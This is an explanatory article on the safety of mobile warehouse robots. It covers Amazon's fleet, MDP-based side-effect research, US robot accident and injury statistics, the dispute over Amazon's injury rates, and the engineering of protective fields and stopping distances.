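# Safety of cooperating mobile robots in warehouses and kitchens, in practice and in simulation

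## Robot fleets on shared floors and the harms at issue

Mobile warehouse robots are driverless vehicles that carry goods between storage areas, the people who pick and pack orders, and the loading docks. A large site may run thousands of them at once, on floors where people also work. Some commercial kitchens use mobile robots too, though far fewer. Two largely separate groups of specialists study the safety of these machines. Safety engineers and regulators deal mainly with the familiar danger of a heavy vehicle hitting someone. A smaller group of researchers, working mostly in simulation, studies harm that no robot's task description covers, including harm that occurs only when several robots act at the same time.

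### A shift in a robotic warehouse

In a robotic warehouse, robots bring the shelves to workers, who would otherwise walk the aisles to collect items. Amazon, which runs the largest fleet of this kind, acquired the method in 2012 when it bought the start-up Kiva Systems for $775 million (Schwartz, 2025, *Meet the growing army of Amazon robots working alongside humans*).

Suppose a customer orders a bottle of shampoo. The fleet manager, the software that assigns tasks and routes to all the site's robots, sends a robot to a shelf unit that holds one. Amazon calls such a unit a pod. The robot is flat, and the Hercules model is about 20 centimetres high, according to Huxiu's Chinese report on Amazon's robots, *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). It drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the shampoo. The robot then carries the pod away, and the next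 robot moves up with its pod. Amazon says Hercules can lift 1,250 pounds (567 kilograms) and finds its position by using a camera to read a grid of coded markers on the floor. A site in Kent, Washington, that works this way can handle more than a million items a day, according to Stroh (2026), *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*.

People still have to step in when the machinery fails. Reporters from Fortune (2024) watched a worker steer a faulty robot with a joystick. Some failures also create traffic. Amazon's Vulcan arm reaches into the highest and lowest compartments of a pod so that employees need not climb ladders. Huxiu reports that in the first three months of 2025 Vulcan passed about 19 per cent of its requests to people because it could not plan how to grasp the item. The pods involved, each a half-tonne load, then had to make extra trips across the floor.

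Most of this traffic runs in closed zones. Only authorised robotics specialists may enter the areas where Hercules and the larger Titan robots operate, and pickers stand at the edge. Elsewhere, people and robots share the floor. Amazon's Proteus robot moves carts of packages from the outbound dock area to the loading dock, through areas where employees walk freely. It can haul nearly 900 pounds (about 400 kilograms), according to *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026).

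The industry distinguishes two types of vehicle. An automated guided vehicle (AGV) follows fixed or predefined paths. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from the US public-health agency CDC, describes one example, a driverless forklift that steers by lasers and by reflectors placed around the building. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) senses its surroundings and chooses its own path, so it can go round a pallet that someone has left in the way. Proteus is an AMR. Hercules is harder to classify because it takes its overall direction from central software and travels on a marked grid, but makes some movement decisions itself and has a forward-facing 3D camera that can tell people from pods. For the people on site, the type of vehicle probably matters less than whether they can walk into its path. The technology is also changing, and in June 2026 Amazon unveiled an upgraded mobile robot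 that responds to conversational prompts, according to the Reuters report *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026), published by BNN Bloomberg.

Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025 and put its network at more than 300 facilities. The million looks like a running total of machines deployed since 2012, which may include retired ones. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper written that summer by Amazon engineers on models that forecast how its robots will move, gave the number as "hundreds of thousands". By October 2026 the larger figure was less doubtful, as Scott Dresser, who heads Amazon's robotics business, had told the technology site Ars Technica that the company had over a million robots. Huxiu adds that most of them move goods and only a few thousand are arms that grasp things. Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*, compares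 the fleet with a workforce of 1.5 million, and Koetsier loosely guesses that the robots may number 1.5 million as well. In a single building of its newest type, Amazon coordinates thousands of mobile robots with one system.

### Four kinds of harm

Robots on these floors can do harm in four ways, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the rest.

The most obvious harm is a robot striking a person. Investigators in Washington State examined the death of a worker at a water bottling company in an accident with a laser-guided forklift. The CDC notes that the forklifts at that site had safety sensors, so sensors on a vehicle do not always prevent fatal accidents.

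Robots can also run into one another, spill a load or damage racks and stock. In a closed zone, these collisions are more likely than collisions with people, because few people are there. The harm is mostly to property, but people can be put at risk indirectly when they go in among the machines to clear up.

Robots can also harm workers without colliding with them, and a sensor that stops a robot in front of a person does not prevent this. When robots bring shelves to workers, the workers no longer have to walk but still reach and lift, often at a higher speed. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2023), a study of robots and injuries in warehouses, found that severe injuries were 40 per cent lower with robots and non-severe ones 77 per cent higher. This fits the study's prediction that robots would remove some dangerous tasks while making the remaining ones faster and less varied. Repetitive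 strain is easy to overlook because many safety statistics count injuries that lead to missed working days, and people with chronic complaints may carry on working, as George Mason University points out in *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). One expert worries that robots could, as IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) puts it, "dictate the pace of work".

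The remaining kind of harm comes from several robots together. When one robot carries a large shelf through a narrow corridor shared with people, a worker who wants to pass waits a few seconds. But if four robots on separate errands bring large shelves into the corridor at about the same time, nobody can get through, and a worker may be unable to reach a colleague or an exit. No robot has touched anyone or made a mistake, and any one of them alone would have caused at most a brief inconvenience. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses a blocked corridor of this sort as its main illustration.

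### One robot, one shelf

Most research on side effects describes a robot's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. This model helps explain how competent robots end up blocking a corridor. One robot with one shelf to deliver is enough to illustrate its parts.

A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters to the task. *DeepFleet*, a paper by Amazon's engineers, describes a robot by its position, its heading, its goal and whether it is carrying anything. On a small floor with 50 locations and four possible headings, our robot can be either empty or loaded, which gives 50 × 4 × 2 = 400 states. The goal adds no more states because the robot always goes to the shelf when empty and to the workstation when loaded.

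An action is something the robot can do in a state. The engineers list driving forward, rotating, loading or unloading, and waiting. The probabilities of moving between states account for actions that don't always work, since a wheel may slip and leave the robot where it was. The reward is a number the designer assigns to each step so that a higher total means a better-done job. In this example, each action subtracts one point and each delivery adds 20.

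A policy is a rule that tells the robot which action to take in each state. To compare policies, one works out the total reward that each can expect. If the policy π prescribes action a in state s, the value of that state is

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

where R is the reward for the step, T(s, a, s′) is the chance that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all the states that might come next. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less; for a job as short as this one it can simply be 1. An optimal policy is one that gives every state the highest value it can have.

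Suppose the robot has just lifted the shelf and can reach the workstation and unload in six actions through a corridor, or in nine around the storage block. One action in ten fails and must be repeated, so each takes an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, attempts. The corridor route then loses 6.7 points and has a value of 20 − 6.7 = 13.3. The longer route loses 10 points and has a value of 10. The optimal policy therefore always sends the robot through the corridor.

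### Why a perfect run can still do harm

A packing bench could stand beside that corridor, so close that the packer must step back whenever a shelf goes by. The model represents the corridor as a row of locations, with a one-point penalty for each. Because the packer appears in neither the states nor the reward, the robot's policy scores exactly as well as before.

The packer's problem is a negative side effect, an undesirable result of a robot's behaviour that its model of the task leaves out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines the term this way and gives the example of a robot that must push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. The robot's model includes the time the job takes but not the rug in the way, so the robot dirties the rug by pushing the box across it.

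More computing power or longer training would not help, because the robot already has the best policy for the model it was given. Changing the reward to deduct more than 3.3 extra points for passing the bench would make the detour the better route. But someone must first notice the packer and then decide how many points to deduct for the inconvenience.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) explains why designers often fail to notice such things in advance. A machine may work in places unlike the one where its makers tested it, and users object to different things. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea, doing its job of picking up what lay on the floor, caught the hair of a woman asleep there. The problem was discovered only after the manufacturer had begun selling in Asia.

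Side effects range from trivial to life-threatening, and this research mostly concerns those in between. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) consider only effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic and that do not stop the robot from finishing its task. This excludes a robot running someone over. Strain on a picker's shoulders does not fit the definition neatly, because the operator wants the fast flow of shelves that causes it, though no robot's reward includes the effect on the person at the workstation.

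The blocked corridor is a joint side effect, a negative side effect that arises when several robots act together, though each alone causes little or none. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that each robot's MDP includes everything it needs for its own delivery and omits only the effects of the robots' combined actions. They also assume that these effects do not hinder deliveries, so the harm is easy to miss. When robots jam one another, by contrast, the operator sees deliveries slow down and has reason to act. In *DeepFleet*, Amazon's engineers measure congestion as the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way, which does not include the time a worker spends waiting at the end of a blocked corridor.

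The remedy that worked for the packing bench does not work here either. A fixed penalty on the corridor large enough to change the route would send a lone robot the long way round for no benefit, and a smaller penalty would leave all four robots in the corridor. Whether a trip does harm depends on what the other robots are carrying at that moment, which the 400 states of one robot with one shelf do not include.

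## Accidents and injuries where mobile robots work

US records contain few cases of a mobile robot seriously hurting someone. In most of them, the robot broke a person's leg or foot, and a few people died. The great majority of warehouse injuries happen in other ways. People have disputed since at least 2020 whether robots make those other injuries more or less common, mainly arguing over Amazon's figures.

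### People struck by robots

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, requires employers to report any accident in which a worker is hospitalized, has a body part amputated or loses an eye. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which led to 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

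The difference probably comes from the machines' shapes, since many mobile robots are low or carry their forks near the floor. Sanders and colleagues concluded that collision avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs. This is harder than detecting a whole body in a robot's protective field, the zone in which a detected person makes the robot stop.

The reports include 23 accidents in eight years, fewer than three a year, but they cover only the worst injuries and only part of the country. They leave out about twenty states, including California and Washington, that run their own safety programmes and collect their own reports. They also leave out less serious injuries, such as a badly bruised foot, when the worker went home the same day.

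Records of deaths go back further. The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a census of fatal injuries at work, compiled from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the case descriptions for words such as "robot", "AGV" and "driverless", then read the results. Layne found 41 deaths, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died while someone was maintaining the robot. Where the description gave the kind of maintenance, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

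In 2015, a laser-guided forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling company in Washington State. According to the CDC, an alarm sounded because the vehicle's sensors had detected an object in its path. Investigators believe the man tried to pull away plastic stuck to the forks. The vehicle would stop for an obstruction and restart by itself once the obstruction was gone, unless someone first put it into emergency stop. The sensors worked as designed, but they covered the vehicle's path, and the man was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside their range. When the plastic came free, the forks came down and crushed him.

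Layne thinks the search missed some deaths. The search terms omitted "AMR", for example, and the older descriptions had little detail. Only 10 of the 19 from 1992 to 2004 included the type of robot, compared with 20 of the 22 from the later years. Deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to about 400,000. Each robot may have become less dangerous. Layne suggests the count may also have been steady because US car makers had already been using robots since the 1960s. The data end in 2017, before most of today's warehouse robots arrived.

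Insurance claims include milder injuries. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the files of the state insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. A keyword search found 2,399 possible claims. Three reviewers read each one and kept 1,076. In 917 of these, the insurer paid only for medical care because the worker missed no more than seven days of work. The other 159 claims cost $7.6 million of the $8.3 million total, or about $48,000 each.

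About a fifth of the Ohio claims were for overexertion, such as straining one's back while loading parts for a robot. Three-quarters of the claims came from people working with robot arms, so vehicles can account for at most a quarter. In one case, an employee reached under an AGV for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand. The yearly number of claims fell by about half over the two decades. Employers with enough money can insure themselves, so the claims may leave out some operators of the largest warehouses.

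Manufacturing accounts for three-quarters of the Ohio claims and 32 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study. The share is even higher in South Korea, where *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 robot accidents between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Most of what researchers know about robot accidents therefore comes from factories and stationary machines.

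### Hours spent near robots

None of these counts is a rate. To get one, the number of injuries has to be set against the time people were at risk. The annual US survey of injuries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), uses the formula

rate = (N / EH) × 200,000

where N is the number of injuries and EH the hours that all employees worked in the year. The 200,000 is what 100 full-time workers put in at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. For mobile robots, EH would have to be the hours that people spend where the robots run, and neither OSHA's reports nor the census includes them.

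Injury counts give little idea of how dangerous it is to work beside a robot unless we also know how many hours people worked near robots. Suppose that 10,000 people had worked full-time among mobile robots throughout the eight years that Sanders and colleagues studied. Over those 160 million hours of work, 27 injuries would be a rate of 0.034 a year per 100 workers. With 100,000 people, the rate would be a tenth of that. A rising number of accidents could mean that robots had become more dangerous or only that there were more of them. Probably only operators can work out the hours, using their own shift records and robot logs.

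Robot-related injuries are hard even to count, because the injury databases have had no standard code for robots. The CDC noted in 2019 that investigators in Washington State were finding cases by keyword search, as Layne and the Ohio researchers did. In 2023 Layne reported that the Bureau was exploring separate codes for robots.

### An AGV and a packed floor in 2019

One accident shows how a person can lose protection without anything changing on the floor. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, summarises the OSHA record of it in *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*.

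On 24 May 2019, an employee was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle (AGV) made by the company Messersi. The AGV's software had excluded the area where she was working, but someone changed it to treat the area as "free". The AGV then set down a pallet of sorted tile there and pinned her between two pallets. A co-worker tried to use the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. She went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip.

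The AGV put a load in a place that its software listed as available. As far as the account goes, it did not stray from its route or misjudge a distance. The worker's safety had depended on that listing, and a person on the floor could not see it change. The packer beside the corridor faced a similar problem.

It is unclear from the summary who changed the software, why, or whether anyone told the people working there. It is also unclear why the AGV's sensors failed to stop it. They may have covered the vehicle's path but not the space into which it lowers a load, though this is a guess. Two safeguards failed one after the other, first the excluded area and then the emergency stop. A site that reviews changes to its robots' map as carefully as changes to their brakes might have caught the first failure.

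### Robots striking robots

An AGV can also injure a worker who is attending to another AGV. On 12 June 2021, a worker was attending to one AGV when a second approached and struck him in the leg with its forks, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, which also draws on an OSHA record. The blow broke his leg, and he went to hospital. Closing the surrounding floor to other traffic or fitting the second vehicle with a sensor that could detect a person beside a machine might have protected him. The short account does not cover either measure.

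Injury records leave out collisions in which robots hit only each other, because an entry begins with a hurt person. The best-known collision of this kind became public because of the fire that followed. Ocado, a British online grocer, runs warehouses where robots travel on rails above a large grid of stacked crates and lift out the ones they need. In July 2021 three robots collided on the grid at its site in Erith, south-east London, and a fire broke out. Ocado evacuated the building and cancelled customers' orders.

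Ocado said the collision between the three robots caused the fire. That does not explain why the robots collided or how the impact started a fire. A route-planning mistake, a mechanical fault, or a robot stopping where the software did not expect it to could cause such a collision, and each would need a different repair. The fire shows that keeping people off the grid does not fully protect them, because smoke and flames can spread to the parts of the building where they work.

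### The injury rate in warehousing

Warehouses would have a high injury rate even if no robot ever hit anyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that US employers in warehousing and storage recorded 72,800 injuries and illnesses in 2025, 5.5 per cent fewer than in 2024. Injuries alone came to 70,600, or 4.4 per 100 full-time workers, down from 4.6 in 2024 and compared with 2.2 across all private industry. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, described the same two-to-one ratio in *Amazon's Outsized Role* (2024).

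The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage* page also groups cases by what happened to the worker afterwards. In 2025 there were 4.5 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. In 1.4 of these the worker missed at least a day, and in another 2.5 the worker kept coming in but had to change jobs or do lighter duties. The corresponding rates for private industry as a whole are 0.8 and 0.5, so warehouse workers are nearly twice as likely to miss work through an injury or illness and five times as likely to be moved to a different job or restricted duties.

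Twenty-eight people died at work in the industry in 2023 and 32 in 2024, from all causes. The 2025 figure is overdue. *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters* (Gelman, 2026), a blog post by a workers' compensation lawyer, reports that the Bureau postponed the fatality census in November because data from an important source were late.

These statistics combine warehouses that use robots with those that do not. The small improvement in 2025 could have come from either group, so it is not evidence that robots make warehouses safer or more dangerous. Testing this requires comparing individual sites.

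### A faster pace of work

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, found 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones at Amazon's robotic sites. The study used yearly injury records for 2016 to 2020 from 141 of the company's fulfilment centres, where workers pick and pack orders. It counted an injury as severe if the employee had to miss days of work. Severe injuries are typically broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe ones are typically sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often put the worker on light duty, according to George Mason University, where Greenwood teaches.

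*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* uses a triple difference, which extends a common method for estimating effects without an experiment. The ordinary version compares how injury rates change at sites that get robots and at sites that do not. If the rate drops by two at the sites with robots and by one at the others, the estimated effect of the robots is a drop of one. Anything that affected all the sites equally, such as a new company rule about reporting, cancels out. A triple difference adds another comparison, for instance between busy and quiet periods, to remove influences that affected only one group of sites.

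This is better than comparing the two groups' averages. But Amazon did not choose at random which sites would have robots, so the estimate still assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without them. The published abstract appropriately describes the robots as "associated with" the changes.

The researchers attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace. They read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but also reported much higher targets, in some cases two to three times as many items an hour as at traditional sites. Some said the repetition burned them out, and others said they "zone out". People who post online are not a random sample of the workforce, so the posts are better evidence of how the pace might cause injuries than of how many workers it affects.

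The timing of the injuries also supports the idea that speed matters. According to George Mason University, the increase was sharpest around the Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, when orders peak. This finding must rest on records more detailed than yearly totals. The seasonal pattern does not prove that managers' targets are to blame, because busy weeks would bring more lifting, and so more injuries, even if robots caused strain simply by changing how people reach and lift.

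Software helps set the pace of work. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of how Amazon's fulfilment centres track their workers, describes how warehouses use algorithms to generate productivity rates and a pace in real time. The employer checks data from each worker's handheld device against fixed targets. In principle, the operator could use the time workers no longer spend walking for rest or a change of task, but how much of it becomes extra picking depends on the targets.

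Part of the result may reflect how much light work sites can offer injured workers. Whether a worker misses a day depends on this as well as on the injury. If robotic sites had more light work, the same sprained wrist could count as severe at a traditional site and non-severe at a robotic one. Current industry rates suggest that this could not explain most of the rise in non-severe injuries. Of 4.5 cases per 100 workers, 1.4 involve missed days and 3.1 do not. Cutting the first group by 40 per cent removes about 0.6 cases, while raising the second by 77 per cent adds about 2.4. Even if every case missing from the first group had moved to the second, about three-quarters of the increase would remain unexplained.

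### The dispute over Amazon's rates

Other investigators had concluded that serious injuries were more common at the robotic sites. Reveal, a publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, obtained internal company records and found that the serious-injury rate between 2016 and 2019 was more than 50 per cent higher at warehouses with robots, according to Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020). Reveal also found that the rate at a warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found a similar difference for 2019. Robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, a rate more than 54 per cent higher than at other sites, as quoted in OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*.

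Amazon disagreed, telling Reveal that automation was "making jobs safer and more efficient", as quoted in The Verge Today's *Amazon warehouses robots higher injury rates report reveal*. Amazon later published its own comparison, and says that in 2022 the rates of all recordable injuries and of lost-time injuries were both lower at its robotics sites than elsewhere.

Reveal and the union coalition found serious injuries about 50 per cent higher with robots, while Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found severe injuries 40 per cent lower, partly for the same years. Much of the conflict comes from the definitions. Reveal and the coalition counted an injury as serious if the worker missed days, was put on restricted duties or was moved to another job. US officials call this measure DART (days away, restricted or transferred), and *Worker Safety and Health*, a report by Congress's audit office, the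 GAO, also uses it. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran count an injury as non-severe if the worker is put on light duty, and these workers are the largest group of injured warehouse workers.

The Bureau's 2025 warehousing rates can be used to check how much this matters. The table uses them as the baseline for a site without robots and applies the changes that the three researchers found.

| Outcome for the worker | Without robots, per 100 full-time workers | Change found with robots | With robots |
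|---|---|---|---|
| Missed days of work | 1.4 | −40% | 0.8 |
| Restricted duties or transfer | 2.5 | +77% | 4.4 |
| Either of these (DART) | 3.9 | +35% | 5.3 |

On these numbers, the same site would have 40 per cent fewer severe injuries by the researchers' definition and 35 per cent more serious injuries by the coalition's, so both sides could be right. The combined rate rises whenever lighter injuries make up more than about a third of the total, and in warehousing they make up nearly two-thirds. They would have to make up about four-fifths for the increase to reach the coalition's 54 per cent.

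The calculation is rough because it uses the whole industry's rates for 2025 instead of Amazon's for 2019, and assumes that the 77 per cent applies equally to light-duty cases and to the small number of milder ones. Differences in method may account for the rest of the gap. The coalition compared the average rates of two groups of buildings, which can differ in size, staffing and the goods they hold as well as in robots. The rise at Tracy was measured over time at a single site, which Reveal chose because the rise was so steep.

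Differences in definition do not fully explain the disagreement with Amazon. A lower lost-time rate at robotic sites agrees with what Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found, but a lower rate of all recordable injuries does not, since adding the milder cases to the table's figures gives a total about 40 per cent higher with robots. The disagreement may be due to timing, because the study ends in 2020 and Amazon's figures are for 2022, by which time the company may have improved its workstations. It may also be due to the choice of sites. The researchers compared fulfilment centres with one another, whereas Amazon's "non-robotics sites" may include other kinds of building, such as the depots from which vans leave. The counts of injuries and hours worked at each site would show which explanation is right.

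Some figures cited in this argument compare companies that differ in much besides their machines, so they are not evidence about robots. In 2020 Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 employees and Walmart's had 2.5, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by OnLabor. Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon's safe new robot won't fix its worker injury problem*, an extract from a Wired article, says the coalition found the same pattern for 2021. Some figures are also older than they appear. Humanoid Liability's *Amazon Warehouse Robotics Injury Guide*, a web page for injured workers, gives the 54 per cent figure in the present tense, although it describes 2019.

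In a letter to Amazon's chief executive, the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) accused the company of a "calculated decision not to implement adequate worker protections", and listed workstation design, the required pace and medical care among the causes of harm. In its December 2024 report, the committee blamed the company's "obsession with speed". According to Humanoid Liability's summary, the committee concluded that Amazon had knowingly passed over safety improvements because they might reduce productivity. Amazon rejected the report.

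The Verge Today reports, from Reveal's documents, that Amazon had tried measures recommended by OSHA, such as an extra rest break and moving workers between jobs during the day, but had not introduced them widely. The company evidently knew of ways to reduce strain, but this does not establish why it held back or separate the effect of robots from that of the targets. If the targets cause most of the harm, a robotic site with lower targets could keep the drop in severe injuries and avoid much of the rise in other injuries. None of the published comparisons tests this, because doing so would require robotic sites that differ in their targets but are otherwise alike.

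### Injuries missing from the logs

The national survey depends on employers' injury logs, which are incomplete. Gelman recounts that the Bureau's own researchers could find only about 70 per cent of eligible compensation claims from Washington State in the survey's records. Outside estimates of the share it misses range from 20 to 70 per cent. The survey is worst at picking up claims filed long after the injury and conditions less obviously due to work, such as carpal tunnel syndrome and inflammation, which fast, repetitive picking would be expected to cause.

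The comparison of robotic and traditional sites depends on whether both kinds miss the same share of strains. If supervisors at both record half of them, the increase is still 77 per cent, though the true number of injured people is twice the recorded number. The real increase is larger than 77 per cent if supervisors at the busier robotic sites record a smaller share than those at traditional sites, and smaller if they keep more careful records.

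Fewer people are now available to check the injury figures. The number of OSHA inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lost about 19 per cent of its full-time staff between January 2025 and August 2026. Gelman sees no sign that anyone altered the figures, and notes that reported injuries across private industry began to decline before the cuts.

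## How a mobile robot avoids hitting a person

A mobile robot can avoid a person by driving around them or by stopping. Driving around them depends on complex software that can make mistakes in interpreting the surroundings and picking a new path, so makers rely on stopping for safety. A sensor monitors a protective field around the robot, and when something enters the field, simpler equipment stops the robot regardless of what the navigation software is doing.

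### One stop, from scanner to brakes

Suppose a loaded robot is driving down an aisle at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, when a picker steps out from between two racks ahead. A laser scanner on the robot's front, about 20 centimetres above the floor, sweeps infrared pulses from side to side and times each pulse's return to measure the distance to the nearest surface in that direction. A pulse reflects off the picker's shin, and the measured distance places the shin inside the protective field, an area whose outline an engineer has stored in the scanner.

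Dust can reflect a pulse too, so the scanner usually waits for another sweep or two to confirm the reading. It then switches off the signal it has been sending to the safety controller, a small computer that handles only the safety devices. The controller cuts the power to the drive motors and to the brakes, which need electricity to stay open. Springs push the brakes shut, and the robot stops.

Each step is triggered by the loss of a signal or power, so a cut cable or a dead battery also stops the robot. Some robots brake with their motors and cut the power only once they have stopped, which is gentler on a tall load.

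The robot must also not start moving again too soon. The current edition of ISO 3691-4, the main international standard for these vehicles (*Industrial trucks*, 2023), includes a clause on preventing them from restarting by themselves, as the laser-guided forklift in the Washington State accident could.

### Two separate layers

Navigation software is a large program that combines maps, sensor data and instructions from the fleet manager, and its makers update it often. Nobody can test it in every situation. The safety layer has only a few inputs and one main output, a stop, so engineers can list the ways each part might fail and check that the robot still halts. Because this layer is separate from the navigation software, a navigation error that sends the robot towards a person should result only in a delay.

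Safety-rated equipment is built and tested to keep the chance of a dangerous failure below a stated limit. A dangerous failure leaves a safety function unable to work when someone needs it, as when a brake no longer closes. Engineers grade safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to level e. ISO 3691-4 sets the levels for functions such as person detection and braking, according to *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023), a page from the safety equipment maker Pilz. Level d, a common choice for detecting people, requires a rate of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of running.

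That limit applies to each robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, runs for six million hours in total, so it could have almost six such failures a year and still meet level d. A failure would hurt someone only if a person was in the robot's way before anybody noticed the fault. The rating covers only the equipment, so even a perfectly reliable scanner gives little protection if an engineer has drawn its field too short.

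*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports tests of a Pepper robot meant for a public library. The robot detected objects in most trials, but its camera was not safety-rated, so the testers could not count its collision avoidance as a certified protection. The remaining protection was the bumper, which works only on contact. To measure the force of a collision, the testers drove the robot at 0.3 metres a second into devices that imitate human tissue. Under remote control the robot went faster, and the force exceeded the acceptable limit.

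### Stopping distance

The protective field has to be at least as long as the distance the robot needs to stop. If the robot travels at speed v, takes a time t to respond and then brakes at a steady rate a, that distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the robot travels at full speed before the brakes act. The second is the distance it travels while braking, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2.

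A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, travels 0.45 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, 1.2 metres in all. At 3 metres a second it needs 3.9 metres to stop. Doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) report in *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* that most industrial AGVs have a top speed of 2 to 3 metres a second and carry between one and eight tons.

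These distances assume that the person stands still. For fixed machines, engineers use a formula from another standard, ISO 13855, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets out as

S = K·T + C

Here S is the distance between the safeguard and the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time the machine takes to stop, and C allows for how far someone can reach in before the sensor reacts. The standard sets K at 1.6 metres per second for a walking person. A mobile robot also moves towards the person, so S must also include its stopping distance. The table leaves out C.

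| Robot's speed | Robot's stopping distance | Time to stop | Distance a person walks in that time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.6 s | 1.0 m | 1.2 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m | 1.3 s | 2.1 m | 3.3 m |
| 3.0 m/s | 3.9 m | 2.3 s | 3.7 m | 7.6 m |

If a robot travelling at 1.5 metres a second has a field of only 1.2 metres and someone walks straight at it, they collide about 0.4 seconds after the person enters the field. By then the brakes have barely begun to act, and the robot is still moving at nearly 1.4 metres a second. Most people would see the robot and step aside, but someone carrying a large box might not.

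Even the longer distances do not cover everyone. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, excludes people who run, jump or fall towards a machine, and children under 14.

On a busy floor, someone would often be inside a 7.6-metre field, and the robot would hardly move. One solution is to slow the robot before stopping it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes this for fixed robot arms, with a larger warning field around the protective field. The arm runs at full speed while the warning field is clear. It slows in proportion as a person approaches, reaching half speed when they are halfway through the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field. The designers chose this rule partly because a safety assessor can easily understand it.

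The same approach helps a mobile robot a lot. If the robot in the example has slowed to 0.5 metres a second by the time a person reaches its protective field, a field about 1.2 metres long is enough, even if the person is walking towards the robot.

The scanner therefore stores several fields, and the safety controller selects a longer one as the wheels turn faster. The controller needs a reliable speed measurement, because if the reading is too low, it will select a field that is too short. Sensing range also matters. Chen, an engineer at the sensor maker Orbbec, advises buyers in *How to choose the right perception for mobile robots* (2026) to judge a sensor by its range with their own surfaces and lighting instead of its advertised maximum.

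A dusty floor or a heavier load can also weaken braking, perhaps to only 1 metre per second squared. The robot would then need about 1.6 metres to stop from 1.5 metres a second, so a field sized for 1.2 metres would be 40 centimetres too short. Engineers should size the field for the worst load and floor that the site allows.

### Where protective fields fail

An ordinary safety scanner checks one flat slice near the floor, so a load that sticks out above that slice can hit someone whose legs are outside the detection field. ISO 3691-4 defines a vehicle's path as the area swept by the vehicle and its load, so the field has to cover the widest load as well as the chassis. The scanner can also miss a hand reaching down or a person kneeling under raised forks.

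*Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) proposes ways to detect objects right beside a robot. In the simplest, a small laser projects a red stripe and a camera raises an alert when something breaks it. Another method estimates an object's height from how far the light shifts, and a third uses computer vision to recognise objects such as hands and feet. Such sensors could help prevent the leg and foot injuries that are most common in the US accident reports.

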